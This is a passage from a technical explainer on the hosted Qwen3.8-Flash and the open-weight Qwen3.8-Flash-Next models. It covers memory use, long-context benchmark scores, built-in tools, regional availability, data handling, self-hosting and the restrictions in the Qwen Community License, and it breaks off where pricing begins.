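YaRN makes room for more positions, but the machine still has to store the text. Engineers call the attention layers' stored keys and values the KV cache. Each of the downloadable model's 12 attention layers has two key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes

$$12 \times 2 \times 256 \times 2 \times 2 = 24{,}576 \text{ bytes},$$

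where one of the factors of 2 is for the key and the value and the last is for the two bytes. That comes to about 6.4 GB at 262,144 tokens and 24.6 GB at a million. The drafting layer, if the user turns it on, needs some more.

QSA's search index adds 768 bytes per token across the 12 layers, or about 0.2 GB at the native length and 0.8 GB at one million tokens. According to LMSYS, SGLang keeps individual search keys only for the unfinished block at the end, which makes the index 80% smaller than if SGLang kept them all.

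The developer's analysis on Qwen's Hugging Face page gives the same total, 24.75 kibibytes per token including the index. Counted the same way, Qwen3.8-27B needs 64 kibibytes per token, or about 65.5 GB for a million tokens, because it has more attention layers and stores more for each.

The saving comes from having few attention layers. QSA keeps all keys and values, because a passage irrelevant to one token may matter to the next. The 36 Gated DeltaNet layers need about 57 MB for their memory matrices at 16 bits per number, however long the text is.

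QSA reduces how much of the cache the model has to read. The developer estimates that at 262,144 tokens of context, the model reads about 240 mebibytes for each new token, compared with 16 gibibytes for Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the 240 mebibytes comes from scanning the index.

One million-token cache is small compared with the weights. But each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, and ten caches of a million tokens each would take about 250 GB. On four Nvidia H200 chips, LMSYS could fit 1.84 million tokens in total. Moving the n-gram table to the computer's ordinary memory raised that to 3.28 million, enough for three full-length conversations instead of one, with little change in speed.

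### RULER and MRCR

Qwen has tested the open-weight model beyond its native window with two benchmarks. RULER consists of 13 artificial tasks whose inputs can be made any length. Eight are retrieval tasks, in which the model must find one or more planted facts, such as the number that belongs to a given key. In the other five, the model follows a chain of variable assignments, picks out the most common words in a list, or answers questions about a few paragraphs hidden among many.

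MRCR, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the version with eight "needles", the user makes the same request eight times, such as asking for a poem about rivers, and gets a different response each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of these responses, say the fifth, word for word. The score measures how closely its text matches the original.

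*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives these results for the model with QSA and for a version with full attention. Each RULER score is an average over a range of context lengths.

| Test and length | With QSA | With full attention |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.89 | 99.84 |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.62 | 99.81 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 98.95 | 97.65 |
| RULER, 512K–1M | 93.00 | 90.08 |
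| MRCR, 128K | 95.98 | 97.14 |
| MRCR, 256K | 93.00 | 94.20 |
| MRCR, 512K | 40.53 | 30.66 |
| MRCR, 1M | 26.44 | 20.71 |

Scores on both tests are nearly perfect up to 256K. Beyond that, the RULER score declines slowly, while the MRCR score falls by more than half in a single doubling of the length. At a million tokens, the MRCR score may not be far above what random guessing would get. A model that reproduced one of the eight poems at random would be right one time in eight and get a little partial credit otherwise.

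One reason for the gap is that RULER's targets are usually distinct. If a task asks for the number that belongs to a particular key, the model can find it by searching for the key. In MRCR, all eight pieces answer the same request, so the model has to work out which came fifth. That requires reliable information about order over hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is the kind of information most likely to degrade outside the range of positions the model was trained on.

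Answer length matters too. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) lists RULER's official limits, which range from 30 generated tokens for tracking variables to 128 for the retrieval tasks. In MRCR, the model has to copy a whole piece of writing, and it can mistakenly switch to one of the other seven pieces at any point.

RULER's average also includes tasks that are easy at almost any length. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tests several attention methods on texts of up to 10 million tokens. All but one method score at least 95% on finding a single planted fact in texts of up to 5 million tokens. At 10 million, every method's score falls to 5% or less on extracting common words and on the two hardest tasks with many similar keys. A RULER average of 93 could therefore hide a serious weakness in a few tasks, and Qwen doesn't publish scores for each task.

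QSA scores about a point lower than full attention on MRCR up to 256K tokens, but clearly higher beyond that. This may be because QSA always attends to about 2,000 tokens. Full attention spreads its weight over far more tokens than in training, which can leave too little on the relevant ones. Qwen doesn't give the number of test examples or a margin of error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

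In practice, the kind of task probably matters as much as the length. Searching a 700,000-token archive for one clearly worded clause resembles RULER. The model is much more likely to make mistakes when comparing eight drafts of the same contract or finding the third of several similar errors in a log, which are closer to MRCR.

### What tests of related models add

Outside researchers do not appear to have published a long-context test of either Flash model. NVIDIA's developer guide repeats the figures of 262,144 and one million tokens, and its speed comparisons at a million tokens come from Alibaba. Qwen's main coding scores do not measure performance beyond 256K tokens, the window given for those tests in the footnotes that Unsloth reproduces.

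The closest independent evidence is from Kobayashi and colleagues at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. They tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an older and smaller model that also combines Gated DeltaNet with full attention in every fourth layer. For contexts beyond its native 256K window, they used YaRN with a factor of 4. With ordinary full attention, the model scored 84.6 on eight-needle MRCR at 128K, 65.5 at 256K and 56.4 at 512K.

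The older model performs much worse than the new one at 256K but better at 512K. Its performance declines gradually, with no sudden drop where the native window ends, so a collapse at that point is probably avoidable for models of this type.

The MRCR score may collapse because Qwen ran its tests without YaRN. The technical report gives no scaling method for lengths above 262,144 tokens, and without one the ten slow pairs would reach unfamiliar angles at exactly the lengths where the score collapses. If so, users who turn on YaRN could get better results than Qwen did.

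But the two sets of tests differ in other ways. Kobayashi and colleagues let the model reason before answering, which could help it count the eight pieces. Qwen probably tested a version from before post-training, judging by where the comparison appears in its account of training. Until someone runs the released weights on MRCR with and without YaRN, 40.53 is the best available figure for 512K, though it may be too low.

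Kobayashi and colleagues also used LongBench-v2, a set of questions about real documents. The older model answered 64.4% correctly on texts of up to 256K tokens and 66.2% on longer ones. Few of the texts were that long, so the small rise means little, but there was no sign that accuracy collapsed. On five of the harder RULER tasks, the model averaged 85.7 at 256K, 84.4 at 512K and 73.2 at a million tokens, so even with YaRN its score fell much more in the second doubling than in the first.

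A user on Qwen's Hugging Face page also called a 4-bit copy of the downloadable model "terrible after 150k context". That length is well within the native window, so the need to extend the window can't be the cause. Heavy quantization or a software fault could be, but one report isn't enough to tell which. It is still a reason to test a compressed copy at the intended context length.

### Whether the hosted window is native

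Alibaba Cloud calls the hosted model's million-token window native, but no source says whether Alibaba reached it by further training or with YaRN. The model card specifies only a million tokens "by default", which is consistent with either method.

The hosted model's limits are consistent with it using YaRN. Its context window is exactly 1,000,000 tokens, the maximum Qwen gives for the downloadable model with YaRN on, and the limits on reasoning and answer length also match. Alibaba could avoid YaRN's harm to performance on short texts by sending short requests to servers without YaRN and long ones to servers with it. Customers would still see one model with a million-token window and no setting to change.

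Alibaba Cloud used similar wording when it introduced Qwen3.5, describing the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus as having "a 1M context window by default" along with built-in tools. A longer default window therefore looks like a standard feature of Alibaba's paid service, whatever method Alibaba uses to provide it.

The larger Qwen3.8-Max is some evidence that the weights really differ. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the downloadable version of Max lacks both the million-token window and image input. Alibaba evidently leaves some abilities of its hosted models out of the files it publishes. But the window may be missing only because the downloadable files come with YaRN turned off, as they do for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

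YaRN, or something like it, seems the more likely explanation, because it needs no further training and Qwen already recommends it. Running MRCR on both models at 512K and one million tokens, with YaRN enabled for the open-weight model, could provide evidence. Similar scores would be consistent with a shared method, while a much higher score for the hosted model would suggest that Alibaba had trained it further on long texts.

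## Built-in tools and control over the model

Both Flash models can use tools such as a search engine. Both support function calling, in which the model writes a request for a tool, and the developer's own program runs the tool and returns the result. A built-in tool runs on Alibaba's computers instead. The customer switches it on and gets an answer that already draws on what the tool found.

### One web search in each case

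Suppose a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. A customer of the hosted model sends the question to Alibaba with web search switched on, and the model decides whether to search. If it does, Alibaba rewrites the question into search queries, runs them, and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's prompt. The model can then search again or answer. Alibaba returns the answer with the web addresses of the sources.

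The customer pays for the search and for the text it adds to the prompt, which counts as input. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's guide *联网搜索* ("Web search", November 2026), a short weather question grows from 10 input tokens to 1,953. A thousand searches of this kind cost 4 yuan in Beijing and 73.39 yuan in Singapore, about 18 times as much.

With the downloadable model, the developer writes a description of a search function that gives its name, purpose and arguments. The developer's program sends this to the model with the question. If the model needs a search, it writes a call containing the function's name and a query, then stops. The serving program, such as SGLang, converts the call into a structured message. The developer's program reads the message, sends the query to a search provider and passes the results back to the model, which answers or makes another call. The developer pays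 for the searches and for running the model.

In both cases, the model decides whether to search. Alibaba's version saves the developer from building the loop, but it can skip a search without reporting an error. This happens when a customer exceeds Alibaba Cloud's limit of 15 searches per second across all models, and the model may then answer from memory. Alibaba also says that questions in English trigger searches less reliably, and recommends asking in Chinese or forcing a search.

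Customers of the hosted model can also use function calling with a search provider of their choice. Alibaba sells web search separately through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The first 2,000 calls are free, and further calls cost 29 yuan per thousand. Alibaba Cloud documents this service for coding programs such as Claude Code, so someone running the downloadable model could probably use it too.

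### The tools Alibaba provides

Most built-in tools work best, or only, through the Responses API, a request format that Alibaba adapted from OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud's *Create a response* lists qwen3.8-flash as a supported model and describes seven tools. A customer turns on a tool by adding its type to the request's list of tools.

| Tool | Type | What it does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | `web_search` | Searches the internet | Also works in other request formats |
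| Web extractor | `web_extractor` | Reads the content of web pages | Needs web search and thinking switched on |
| Code interpreter | `code_interpreter` | Runs Python code in an isolated environment | Needs thinking switched on |
| Text-to-image search | `web_search_image` | Finds images that match a description | Responses API only |
| Image search | `image_search` | Finds images similar to a given one | Responses API only |
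| File search | `file_search` | Searches the customer's documents on Alibaba's platform | One document collection per request |
| MCP | `mcp` | Calls an outside service that the customer names | Up to 10 services |

Alibaba explicitly lists the Flash model as supporting web search, the code interpreter, file search and MCP. Its support for the other three tools is less certain, because the reference describes them without listing the models that support them. EmpirioLabs, which resells access to the hosted model, advertises "five built-in tools". It probably means the first five in the table, since the last two connect the model to documents or services the customer supplies.

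Alibaba also accepts requests in its own DashScope format, OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, and Anthropic's format. In DashScope and Chat Completions, customers turn on search by setting `enable_search` to true. They can then force a search or limit it to certain websites, but the hosted Flash model can't search in several rounds in these formats. The Responses API allows several rounds, but Alibaba lists forced search as unsupported there. Anthropic's format is meant for programs such as Claude Code, and search works in direct calls only if the request is identified as coming from such a program.

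Another drawback of the Responses API is that it reserves about a fifth of the hosted model's context window for tools and reasoning, which leaves roughly 800,000 tokens for input. Alibaba Cloud cuts off anything beyond that without an error message, so a 900,000-token archive would lose about 100,000 tokens.

### Regional limits

Alibaba's documentation is inconsistent about where web search works. In early November 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed it for the hosted Flash model in Beijing and Singapore only. As of 18 November, the search guide also listed the other four regions.

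| Region | Web search, model page | Web search, search guide | Batch inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frankfurt | No | Global scope only | No |
| Tokyo | No | Global scope only | No |
| Hong Kong | No | Global scope only | No |
| Virginia | No | Yes | No |

The "scope" is the area where Alibaba may run the model. A customer in Frankfurt can choose between the EU and Global. The search guide is newer than the model page and lists a fee for the four added regions, so Alibaba has probably extended search to them since it last updated the model page, though it is still worth testing search there before relying on it. Neither page lists search for Frankfurt customers who need all computation to stay in the EU. Function calling works in all six regions, so these customers could still connect their own search provider.

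Batch inference lets a customer upload a file of up to 50,000 requests for Alibaba to process later, at half the normal price. It is available for this model only in Beijing. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, the platform also supports batch inference in Singapore, so the lack of support there is specific to this model.

### Other service features and their self-hosted equivalents

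The hosted model supports structured output, which other programs can read more easily. In the simpler mode, Alibaba ensures that the answer is valid JSON, a common data format. In the stricter mode, the answer must also match a structure that the customer specifies, such as an invoice with a date and an amount. SGLang and vLLM can do the same by blocking any token that would break the required format.

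Context caching helps when many requests repeat the same text, such as questions about one long contract. Alibaba caches repeated text of at least 256 tokens automatically. Customers can also mark text of at least 1,024 tokens for caching, and the cache then lasts five minutes. On a private server, the serving program handles caching, and the owner decides how much memory to give the cache. Caching is harder than usual with the downloadable model because its Gated DeltaNet layers keep only a running summary of the text. To reuse an opening passage, the program needs a copy of that summary saved at the point where the passage ends.

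The hosted model also accepts PDF files through the Responses API, with a limit of 10 pages, or 50 in a document-parsing mode. Anyone self-hosting the open-weight model would first have to convert the pages to text or images.

In Beijing and Singapore, Alibaba bases each customer's token limit on their monthly spending. In the other regions, the limits are usually 30,000 requests and 5 million tokens per minute, or half that for customers in Virginia who keep computation in the United States. Five requests that each fill the million-token window would use up the 5 million tokens for that minute. Self-hosters have no quota, but their hardware limits how much they can use the model.

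| Feature | How a self-hoster gets it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI-compatible API | Included in SGLang and vLLM |
| Function calling | Included, with the right settings for the model |
| Structured output | Included |
| Context caching | Included |
| Batch inference | A script that sends requests one after another |
| Web search and web extractor | Code that connects the model to a search provider |
| Code interpreter | An isolated environment in which to run the code |
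| File search | A searchable index of the documents |
| User accounts, quotas and content filters | Separate software |

Qwen's download page gives a single SGLang command that starts a server with the same interface as OpenAI's API. Agent programs such as Qwen Code can supply some of the missing tools ready-made.

Function calling may need more work than the table suggests. The serving program has to recognise the exact format the model uses for its calls, and the template that formats the conversation has to match. In *Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on vLLM*, the developer allanchan339 (2026) tried several combinations with an earlier Qwen model. Even the best one was worse than the older Qwen3.5-27B at avoiding loops and using tools reliably in long sessions. This is one person's experience with a different model, but it shows the kind of fault that self-hosters have to find themselves. Alibaba maintains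 the serving software and template for the hosted model.

### What the weights make possible

Alibaba Cloud lists fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples, as "Not supported" for the hosted model in every region. It offers fine-tuning in Beijing for other models, including Qwen3.7-Plus. Customers can change the hosted model's behaviour only through what they put in the request, such as instructions, examples or documents.

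Fine-tuning the downloadable model takes powerful hardware. Training every weight with a standard optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's records. The main network has 125 billion weights, so it would need about 2 terabytes. A method called LoRA uses less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. It needs little more memory than the weights themselves, which take up about 250 GB for the main network at 16 bits.

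Anyone with the weights can also choose how much to compress them. Qwen, Unsloth and NVIDIA have published compressed versions, and so have individual users. One example is yobo2u's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, which uses AWQ, a method that tries to preserve the weights that most affect the model's output. Alibaba doesn't say how many bits per weight it uses for the hosted model, and customers can't choose the number.

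Once the files are on a disk, the model runs without an internet connection, so an organisation can use it on an isolated network with whatever tools work there. Unsloth gives a command for running its compressed version of the model directly in a terminal.

Researchers can record which experts the router selects or which blocks of text QSA retrieves as the downloadable model runs, and they can change these choices to see what happens. Anyone running the model can also read all of its written reasoning. Customers of a hosted model see only what the provider sends back, which may not be everything. For the newer Qwen4-Max, Alibaba Cloud can return a summary of the reasoning together with an encrypted part that the customer can't read.

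These freedoms come from having the model's files. Vercel, an American cloud company, sells API access to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under Alibaba Cloud's terms. Its API customers use the same model that others can download, but they don't get this control over it.

### Keeping one version

The downloaded files don't change, and they would still work if Qwen removed the model from Hugging Face. This matters to anyone who needs to repeat an experiment or has tested a product with one particular version.

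Alibaba has replaced the model behind a hosted name before. In June 2025, it moved the name Qwen-Plus to a model from the newer Qwen3 series, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Update of Qwen-Plus/Turbo*. Customers who kept using the name got the new model, which could also switch between thinking and answering directly.

Dated versions, or snapshots, are the usual protection against this. Alibaba offers them for the Flash models of the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 series, and added one for Qwen3.8-Max in September 2026. The Responses API reference lists none for Qwen3.8-Flash, so customers apparently cannot stay on the August version.

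A snapshot wouldn't be permanent either. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud withdrew a group of them in Beijing and Singapore, as announced in its *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models*. One, qwen-vl-max-2025-08-13, was exactly nine months old, going by the date in its name.

Alibaba Cloud gives at least three months' notice before it shuts down a stable model and 14 days for a preview model, according to its *Model decommissioning policy*. Qwen3.8-Flash appears to count as stable, since Alibaba doesn't label it a preview. New users lose access as soon as the notice period begins, and Alibaba may gradually lower the usage limits for existing users. Requests fail after the shutdown date, though Alibaba can postpone or cancel the shutdown. The policy doesn't commit Alibaba to giving notice before it updates a model that remains available.

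### Where the text goes

The customer chooses a region, where Alibaba stores data, and a scope, within which it runs the model. A request goes to the chosen region. Alibaba then forwards it, encrypted, to a computer within the scope and sends the result back to the region.

A Frankfurt customer with Global scope therefore has data stored in Frankfurt, but it may be processed on another continent, possibly in mainland China. Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode*, from January 2026, excludes mainland China from the "International" scope but does not exclude it from "Global". Under the same guide, customers are responsible for ensuring that cross-border processing is legal. Customers in Frankfurt, Hong Kong and Virginia can choose a local scope for the Flash model. In Tokyo, Alibaba lists only Global for Flash, although the platform also has a Japan-only scope.

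Alibaba's statements about whether it stores requests and responses are hard to reconcile. According to its regions guide, Alibaba stores both in the chosen region. But Alibaba Cloud says in its FAQ that it doesn't save conversations sent through the API and keeps only logs with sensitive details removed. Qwen Cloud, the service recommended in the model card for the hosted model, says it processes text in memory and doesn't retain it after sending the response.

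The Responses API is an exception because it stores responses by default. Later requests can refer back to them for seven days to continue the conversation. Setting `store` to false turns this off. Some built-in tools work only through this API, so customers who use them leave conversations on Alibaba's servers unless they change the setting. Anyone sending confidential text would be wise to get the retention rules in a contract.

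Alibaba says it never trains models on API data, but that promise doesn't cover all of its products. Alibaba Cloud says in its terms that it collects what users enter in free model trials, and it tells them not to include personal information. For the consumer app Qwen Chat, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* notes that Alibaba may use "de-identified user content" to improve its models. Testing a prompt in the app before sending it through the API could therefore let Alibaba use the text for training.

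Qwen Cloud also automatically screens all inputs and outputs for "harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content". When web search is on, a page it finds can trigger the filter even if the question was harmless. The customer then gets an error, but the same question may work another time if the search returns different pages.

The downloadable model has no such outside filter, so developers who need one have to add it. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but further training can change that. Text stays on the developer's own machines unless the developer rents servers from a cloud company or connects the model to an outside tool. A self-hosted model with web search still sends its queries to a search provider. Alibaba says it rewrites queries to remove sensitive details before searching, but developers who host the model themselves have to build that protection if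 they want it.

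## What the licence allows

Anyone can download Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the Qwen Community License 1.0 lets most companies build products on it for free. However, a company needs a separate licence from Qwen before using the model commercially if it or an affiliate sells access to language models, or an AI assistant for coding or office work. Customers of the hosted model, Qwen3.8-Flash, agree to Alibaba Cloud's terms instead.

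### The terms, clause by clause

Much of the licence comes word for word from the MIT License, a short and very permissive open-source licence. It gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. Qwen adds deploying, hosting, fine-tuning and making derivative works, and calls all of these "Use". The software includes the weights, the configuration files, the code for running the model and the documentation. A developer could therefore fine-tune the model on legal documents and sell the resulting weights.

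Anyone who passes on a copy must include Qwen's copyright notice and the permission notice.

A commercial product that uses the model must also prominently display the model's name in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue. Both thresholds apply to the product, so a large company can use the model in a small app without displaying the model's name. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes a nearly identical clause that the Chinese AI company Moonshot added to the licence of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025.

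The most restrictive clause concerns two kinds of business, which Qwen calls "Model as a Service" and "AI Work Assistant". If a company or any of its affiliates runs one of these, the company must get a separate licence before using the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. There is no minimum size, so the clause applies even to a one-person start-up. Qwen gives an email address for questions but doesn't state a price, the criteria for approval or how long a decision takes.

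Whether the clause applies depends on what business a company is in, regardless of which model that business uses. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant running on an American model would need a separate licence to use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a recipe app it also owns.

Companies in the restricted businesses may still use the model internally without a separate licence, as long as they don't make the software, its outputs or its capabilities available to any third party.

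Qwen disclaims all warranties on both the software and the model's output. The licence requires users to obey the law and respect other people's intellectual property, but it has no list of prohibited uses and doesn't ban training other models on the output. Some rival licences are stricter about uses, including MiniMax M3's, according to Brand and Lambert's (2026) survey of recent open-weight models, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*.

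### How Qwen defines the restricted businesses

"Model as a Service" means giving a third party access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling an API is the typical case. Passing requests on to models that other companies host doesn't count.

An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent AI product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office productivity. Qwen names two Alibaba products as examples, Qoder and QwenWork. Qwen describes Qoder as a coding platform for "real software development". According to Alibaba, QwenWork is a subscription service that can create documents, summarise group chats and schedule events.

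Qwen excludes three kinds of product from this definition of a work assistant. The first is a tool with a single purpose, such as translation. The second is an assistant for another field. Qwen's examples are the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and the chat feature in AMap, its map app. The third is an assistant that is just one feature of a product with a different main purpose.

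Taken together, the definitions cover direct competitors of Qoder, QwenWork and Alibaba's own model API.

### Five cases

A firm whose engineers use the model to write code needs no separate licence, as long as neither the firm nor any affiliate is in a restricted business. The firm can also ship that code to customers, because the ban on sharing outputs applies only to companies that rely on the internal-use exemption.

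A cloud company that sells access to models does rely on the exemption. If its engineers used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write part of a program and the company published the source code, outsiders would receive some of the model's output. Under a strict reading, that use would no longer be exempt. Qwen may have been thinking only of companies that let outsiders use the model, but the word "outputs" covers more than that. A similar question is whether an app with 200 million users must display the model's name if it contains code the model wrote but doesn't run the model. The clause applies to a model "Used for" a product, which most naturally means that the product has to run it.

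A translation app can probably use the model freely, because Qwen gives translation as its example of a single-purpose tool. However, the exclusion for single-purpose tools appears only in the definition of a work assistant. The app could still count as Model as a Service, because its users choose the text to translate and so arguably control the model's inputs. But if typing in text were enough, almost every AI app would count as Model as a Service and the exclusions would have no effect. An app that fixes the instructions and accepts only the text is therefore fairly safe, while a translation API that lets customers write their own instructions is more likely to count as Model as a Service.

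A start-up that sells an API endpoint for the model needs a separate licence before it serves its first paying customer. This also applies to fine-tuned versions, because the clause covers derivative works. A company that rents out bare servers probably doesn't need one, since its customers install and run the model themselves. Many cloud companies set up a private endpoint for a model the customer picks from a menu. This gives the customer access to inference and control over the inputs, so it probably counts as Model as a Service.

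The maker of a stand-alone coding assistant also needs a separate licence. Coding help inside another product is harder to classify. A script-writing helper in a video editor falls under the exclusion for features, because the program's main purpose is editing video. A traditional code editor with an added AI panel is a borderline case, because the editor's main purpose is coding but perhaps not "AI-assisted coding", and the panel may not be an "independent" product. Office software has the same problem, because one assistant can be both a product and a feature. Alibaba sells QwenWork on its own but also builds it into its workplace app DingTalk.

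An app that only relays requests to another company's server doesn't count as Model as a Service. The company running the server would need the licence. The exclusion covers relaying to "other third parties", so a company probably couldn't avoid the clause by putting the model on a subsidiary's server.

A coding assistant that sends every request to an outside host still counts as an AI Work Assistant, because the definition makes no exception for relaying. Its maker could argue that it doesn't need a licence because it never copies or runs the software, but "Use" is a broad term here and the text doesn't settle the point.

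### The problem with "affiliates"

Qwen doesn't define "affiliates", which could affect companies that have nothing to do with coding tools or model APIs. Commercial contracts often count parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies as affiliates, and set an ownership threshold, such as more than half of the voting shares. Under that definition, LinkedIn would need a separate licence for any commercial use of the model that wasn't purely internal, because its parent, Microsoft, sells access to language models.

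The clause is less clear about smaller stakes. A cloud company may own 20% of a medical start-up, or a venture capital fund may own large stakes in both a game studio and a coding assistant. Without a definition, none of these companies can be sure whether the clause applies to them. The licence also doesn't specify which country's law governs it, so it is uncertain which country's definition a court would use.

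A company's affiliates can also change while it is using the model. If a cloud company bought the game studio, the studio would then have an affiliate in a restricted business, and the licence has no grace period for finding another model.

Brand and Lambert criticise the same gap in the licence of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They argue that the undefined term adds uncertainty and discourages adoption. But GLM's licence has a Chinese version, and Chinese law defines the term it uses. Its clause also applies only to groups with more than US$10 billion in annual revenue, which usually have lawyers. Qwen's clause can affect a company of any size, so the missing definition is a bigger problem in Qwen's licence.

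### Apache 2.0 and the Qwen3.8-Max licence

Qwen3-Next, the preview from September 2025, had no such restrictions. Hugging Face lists its licence as Apache 2.0 at the top of the discussion thread *Will there be dedicated technical report for Qwen3-Next?*, started by Gmc2. Under Apache 2.0, anyone can sell an API or a coding assistant built on the model without asking permission. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

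Apache 2.0 also gives users more legal certainty. It expressly grants patent rights and makes the copyright licence perpetual and irrevocable. The Qwen Community License, like the MIT License, does not mention patents or whether the developer can withdraw permission.

No clause in the licence lets Qwen change the terms for a model that a company has already downloaded. TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) warns that companies building on Qwen inherit "whatever the licence eventually becomes", but that risk applies to companies that plan to move to Qwen4, which could come with any licence.

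Qwen has used custom licences before. One, listed in the ScanCode LicenseDB collection of software licences, required a company to request a licence if its commercial product had more than 100 million monthly active users. By July 2025, Willison was describing all of Qwen's models as under Apache 2.0. The 2026 licence also uses the 100 million figure, but a product of that size now has to display the model's name, and whether a company needs permission depends on its type of business.

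Alibaba used three licensing arrangements within the Qwen3.8 series in August 2026. Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, so a company in a restricted business can use it without asking Qwen. Qwen3.8-Max has its own licence, with the same thresholds for displaying the name. The same two kinds of business reportedly need a separate licence to use Max, but only if they have more than US$50 million in revenue over 12 months.

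| Model | Who needs further permission | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | None |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Model as a Service and AI Work Assistant businesses | None, so any size |
| Qwen3.8-Max | The same two kinds of business | US$50 million in 12 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Model as a Service businesses | US$20 million in 12 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Model as a Service businesses, through a security review | US$10 billion in 12 months |

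The Max licence is more lenient for small companies than the Flash licence. A start-up with US$5 million in annual revenue could sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without a separate licence, but would need one to sell access to the far smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the Max licence's US$50 million threshold a "safe harbor for smaller startups", and the Flash licence has no equivalent.

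Reports differ on which revenue counts toward the US$50 million threshold. According to eWeek, it applies to a business's aggregate revenue, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* links it to the revenue of services and assistants built on the model. The difference would matter to a large company with a small AI product. For Kimi K3, Moonshot counts the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, according to the clause Willison quotes.

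The cost of a separate licence for the Flash model is also unclear. TNW reported on 7 August that Alibaba wanted to charge its largest commercial users, and Forkast describes Alibaba and Moonshot as champions of revenue sharing for open-weight models. Neither report gives terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out later in August.

### Why the model isn't open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software. One of its ten criteria is that a licence must not restrict use of the program in a particular field, such as business. This is meant to stop developers from offering code to everyone except certain commercial users.

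The open-source definition bars licences from discriminating against fields of endeavour, so Qwen's restriction on selling model access and coding assistants conflicts with it. The restriction would still conflict if Qwen approved every request free of charge, because users of open-source software don't have to ask permission. A revenue threshold wouldn't remove the conflict either, so the Max licence also falls outside the definition. The affiliate rule probably also breaks a separate criterion against discrimination between persons or groups, since a company can lose its rights because of who owns it.

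The requirement to display the model's name is less clearly a problem, because the Open Source Initiative has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which can also require an on-screen credit.

Changing the licence to Apache 2.0 would meet these objections, but it might not make the model open source by every definition. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data.

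Qwen announced the Flash model as "open-weight", but eWeek reports that Alibaba promotes Qwen as the world's most-downloaded "open-source model family". Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling Kimi K3 "open weight" in its own materials.

The distinction may have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. TNW points out that Recital 103 denies such exemptions to components that a developer provides for a price or otherwise monetises. Qwen gives the weights away but reserves the right to license them separately to some businesses, so it may not qualify. If it doesn't, Alibaba would have to prepare the documentation. The exemption applies to the model's developer, so losing it wouldn't in itself stop a European company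 from using the model.

Users on Hugging Face objected to the licence only briefly. One asked why the model wasn't under Apache 2.0, and another comment consisted of "Custom license?" and a sad face. The thread includes the full licence text, but Qwen had not explained its choice of licence there by 1 September.

Brand and Lambert argue that such licences create problems for users who have plenty of open and closed alternatives. They also note that Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. In April 2025, Willison wrote that Meta's Llama licence was limiting enough to make some people choose another model. The same could happen with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, particularly at companies with a complicated ownership structure. For a company clearly outside the restricted businesses, the licence differs little from Apache 2.0 in practice.

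### Outside companies that offer the models

Few outside companies appear to sell access to either Flash model. In November 2026, the model directory LLM Reference listed only FlexAI as a provider of the downloadable model. It did not list Vercel, which uses Alibaba Cloud's terms, suggesting that it relays requests to Alibaba's servers. EmpirioLabs resells the hosted model, so its right to do so would come from its agreement with Alibaba, not from the Community License. The cloud company Vultr describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in its documentation, but that doesn't show that it runs the model for customers.

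None of these companies appears to have announced a separate licence from Qwen. They may still be complying with the terms, since such agreements are often private and a company that only relays requests may not need one.

Kimi K3 attracted hosts faster than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. When Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many hosts. Moonshot lets Model as a Service companies with revenue of up to US$20 million host K3 without a separate agreement, so Qwen's stricter terms may have discouraged some hosts. But the number of hosts is weak evidence of the licence's effect, because K3 is also a much larger model that competes with the best available, and serving programs had to add support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's unusual architecture.

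## What each costs to use

Most users will pay less for the hosted model. Outside mainland China, Alibaba charges about 15 US cents per million tokens of input, so occasional use costs very little. The downloadable model needs at least one large GPU, the type of chip that runs such models. A suitable GPU rents for several dollars an hour, even when nobody is sending requests, so self-hosting can save money only if the server stays busy.

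### Alibaba's prices
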